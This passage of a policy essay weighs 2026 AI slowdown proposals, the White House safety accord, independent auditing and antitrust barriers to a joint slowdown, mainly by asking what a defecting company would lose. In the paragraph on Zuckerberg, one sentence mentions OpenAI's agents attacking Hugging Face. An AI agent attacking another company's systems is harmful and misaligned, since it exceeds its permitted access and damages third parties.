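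The trade measures probably don't fully explain the Montreal Protocol's success. According to American government estimates that Barrett cites, the United States would have gained far more than it spent even if it had acted alone, and some chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable penalty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw and faced no penalty for leaving.

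### What the 2026 proposals would bind

The AI proposals and agreements of 2026 can be compared by asking what a defector would lose under each.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a defector loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Anthropic's promises in Amodei's essays | Anthropic, while it keeps them | Anthropic and the outside evaluators it admits | Reputation |
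| Amodei's proposed law | Every frontier developer, if Congress passes it | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Permission to train, use or release a model |
| White House accord | Six companies, but not legally | Auditors working with each company, and its board | Nothing specified |
| US–China hotline and dialogue | Two governments, to keep talking | Nobody | Goodwill |

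In their letter, the employees ask the US government for help with enforcement, but the letter itself provides no means of enforcement. Amodei's first essay goes further, because Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' since mid-October. Their ability to report a broken promise raises p in the formula, but nobody has set an F for breaking one.

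Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) summarises its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
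- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- They would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

The power to block a model matters most for deterrence, because it would apply before a defector had won. It covers internal training as well as release, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping a model to itself.

The waiting period shows how much difference a common rule might make. Acting alone, Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days. We should expect this if waiting hurts a company more when its rivals don't have to wait, although Anthropic may also want to start small. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow over time.

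Zvi supports these principles but doubts that risk reports and tests would constrain companies much, because a company could follow the letter of the rules and ignore their purpose. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and a separate policy that it follows in practice. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is a million dollars per violation, which is negligible for a company valued at more than a trillion dollars.

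Amodei also wants to keep existing liability, so that a careless company pays for the harm it causes. This changes the payoffs in the right direction, but he doesn't think it is enough by itself. Part of the reason is that a company, like the factory, can't pay more than it owns. If a moderate disaster would bankrupt it, it has nothing more to lose in a catastrophic one.

Congress has not passed such a law. According to Punto Informatico, the prospects may be better with the incoming Democratic majority, although President Trump could veto a bill. Some Democrats and their allies want to go further than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

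In the White House accord of 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, work with outside auditors, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. It is voluntary and creates no legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or by about the start of February (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

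Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) provide good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid matters. They studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution. A similar arrangement for AI would stop companies from choosing lenient auditors.

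Very little has changed what the United States or China would lose by racing. In September the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and on further talks. A hotline could prevent a panic after an accident, but it wouldn't reveal a secret training run. Access to advanced computer chips could be a benefit for countries that keep to a limit, like trade under the Montreal Protocol. Under Amodei's plan, however, the United States would keep its export controls while it sought an agreement. If China faces the controls whatever it does, they give it no reason to slow down. The controls may still give American companies a lead that lets them proceed more cautiously, and chips are hard to take back from a country that breaks its word. Renting out computing power would be a safer reward than selling chips, because the owner can switch it off.

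### Antitrust law and the leading companies

US law may currently penalise companies for cooperating. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as such an agreement. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the four companies' coordination could harm paying subscribers. The suit was reported nine days after Amodei's first essay. A successful plaintiff in a private antitrust case can collect three times the damages. Investors may also penalise restraint, since Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week of the essay.

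In his first essay, Amodei asked for a waiver so that the companies could discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging." Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

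Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to agree about. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. A 2014 policy statement reassured companies sharing technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't clearly cover the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown agreement would have to address. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether existing principles were enough.

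Lawyers disagree even about whether competition law favours or forbids an agreement among AI companies to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the same division, thinks an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and so favours competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them. The European Commission has fined carmakers about a billion dollars for the opposite kind of agreement, in which they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

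Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggests that companies need no such agreement because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That is persuasive when the product endangers the customer, but a customer who only wants a capable model has little private reason to pay for protecting strangers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, the victim was another company.

A law that makes every developer wait avoids most of the antitrust problem, because the companies don't have to agree on anything among themselves. Critics could still charge that the leaders would benefit. David Sacks has called the exemption request a pretext for building a cartel. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Amodei's regulation would rest on institutions that Anthropic and its associates control. That is an exaggeration, since by Hot Air's own summary the government would have the power to block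 models. But Bradley Olson reports the more specific worry that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic make it unacceptable to competitors as an evaluator. If a public body assigned and paid the evaluators, as in Gujarat, the companies would have less reason to fear bias.

The cost of compliance is harder to equalise. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Exempting small companies would solve this, but a small company can train a dangerous model if investors give it enough money. A rule that covers only models above a certain capability would spare most newcomers, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would still have to stop and wait just when it was about to overtake the leaders.
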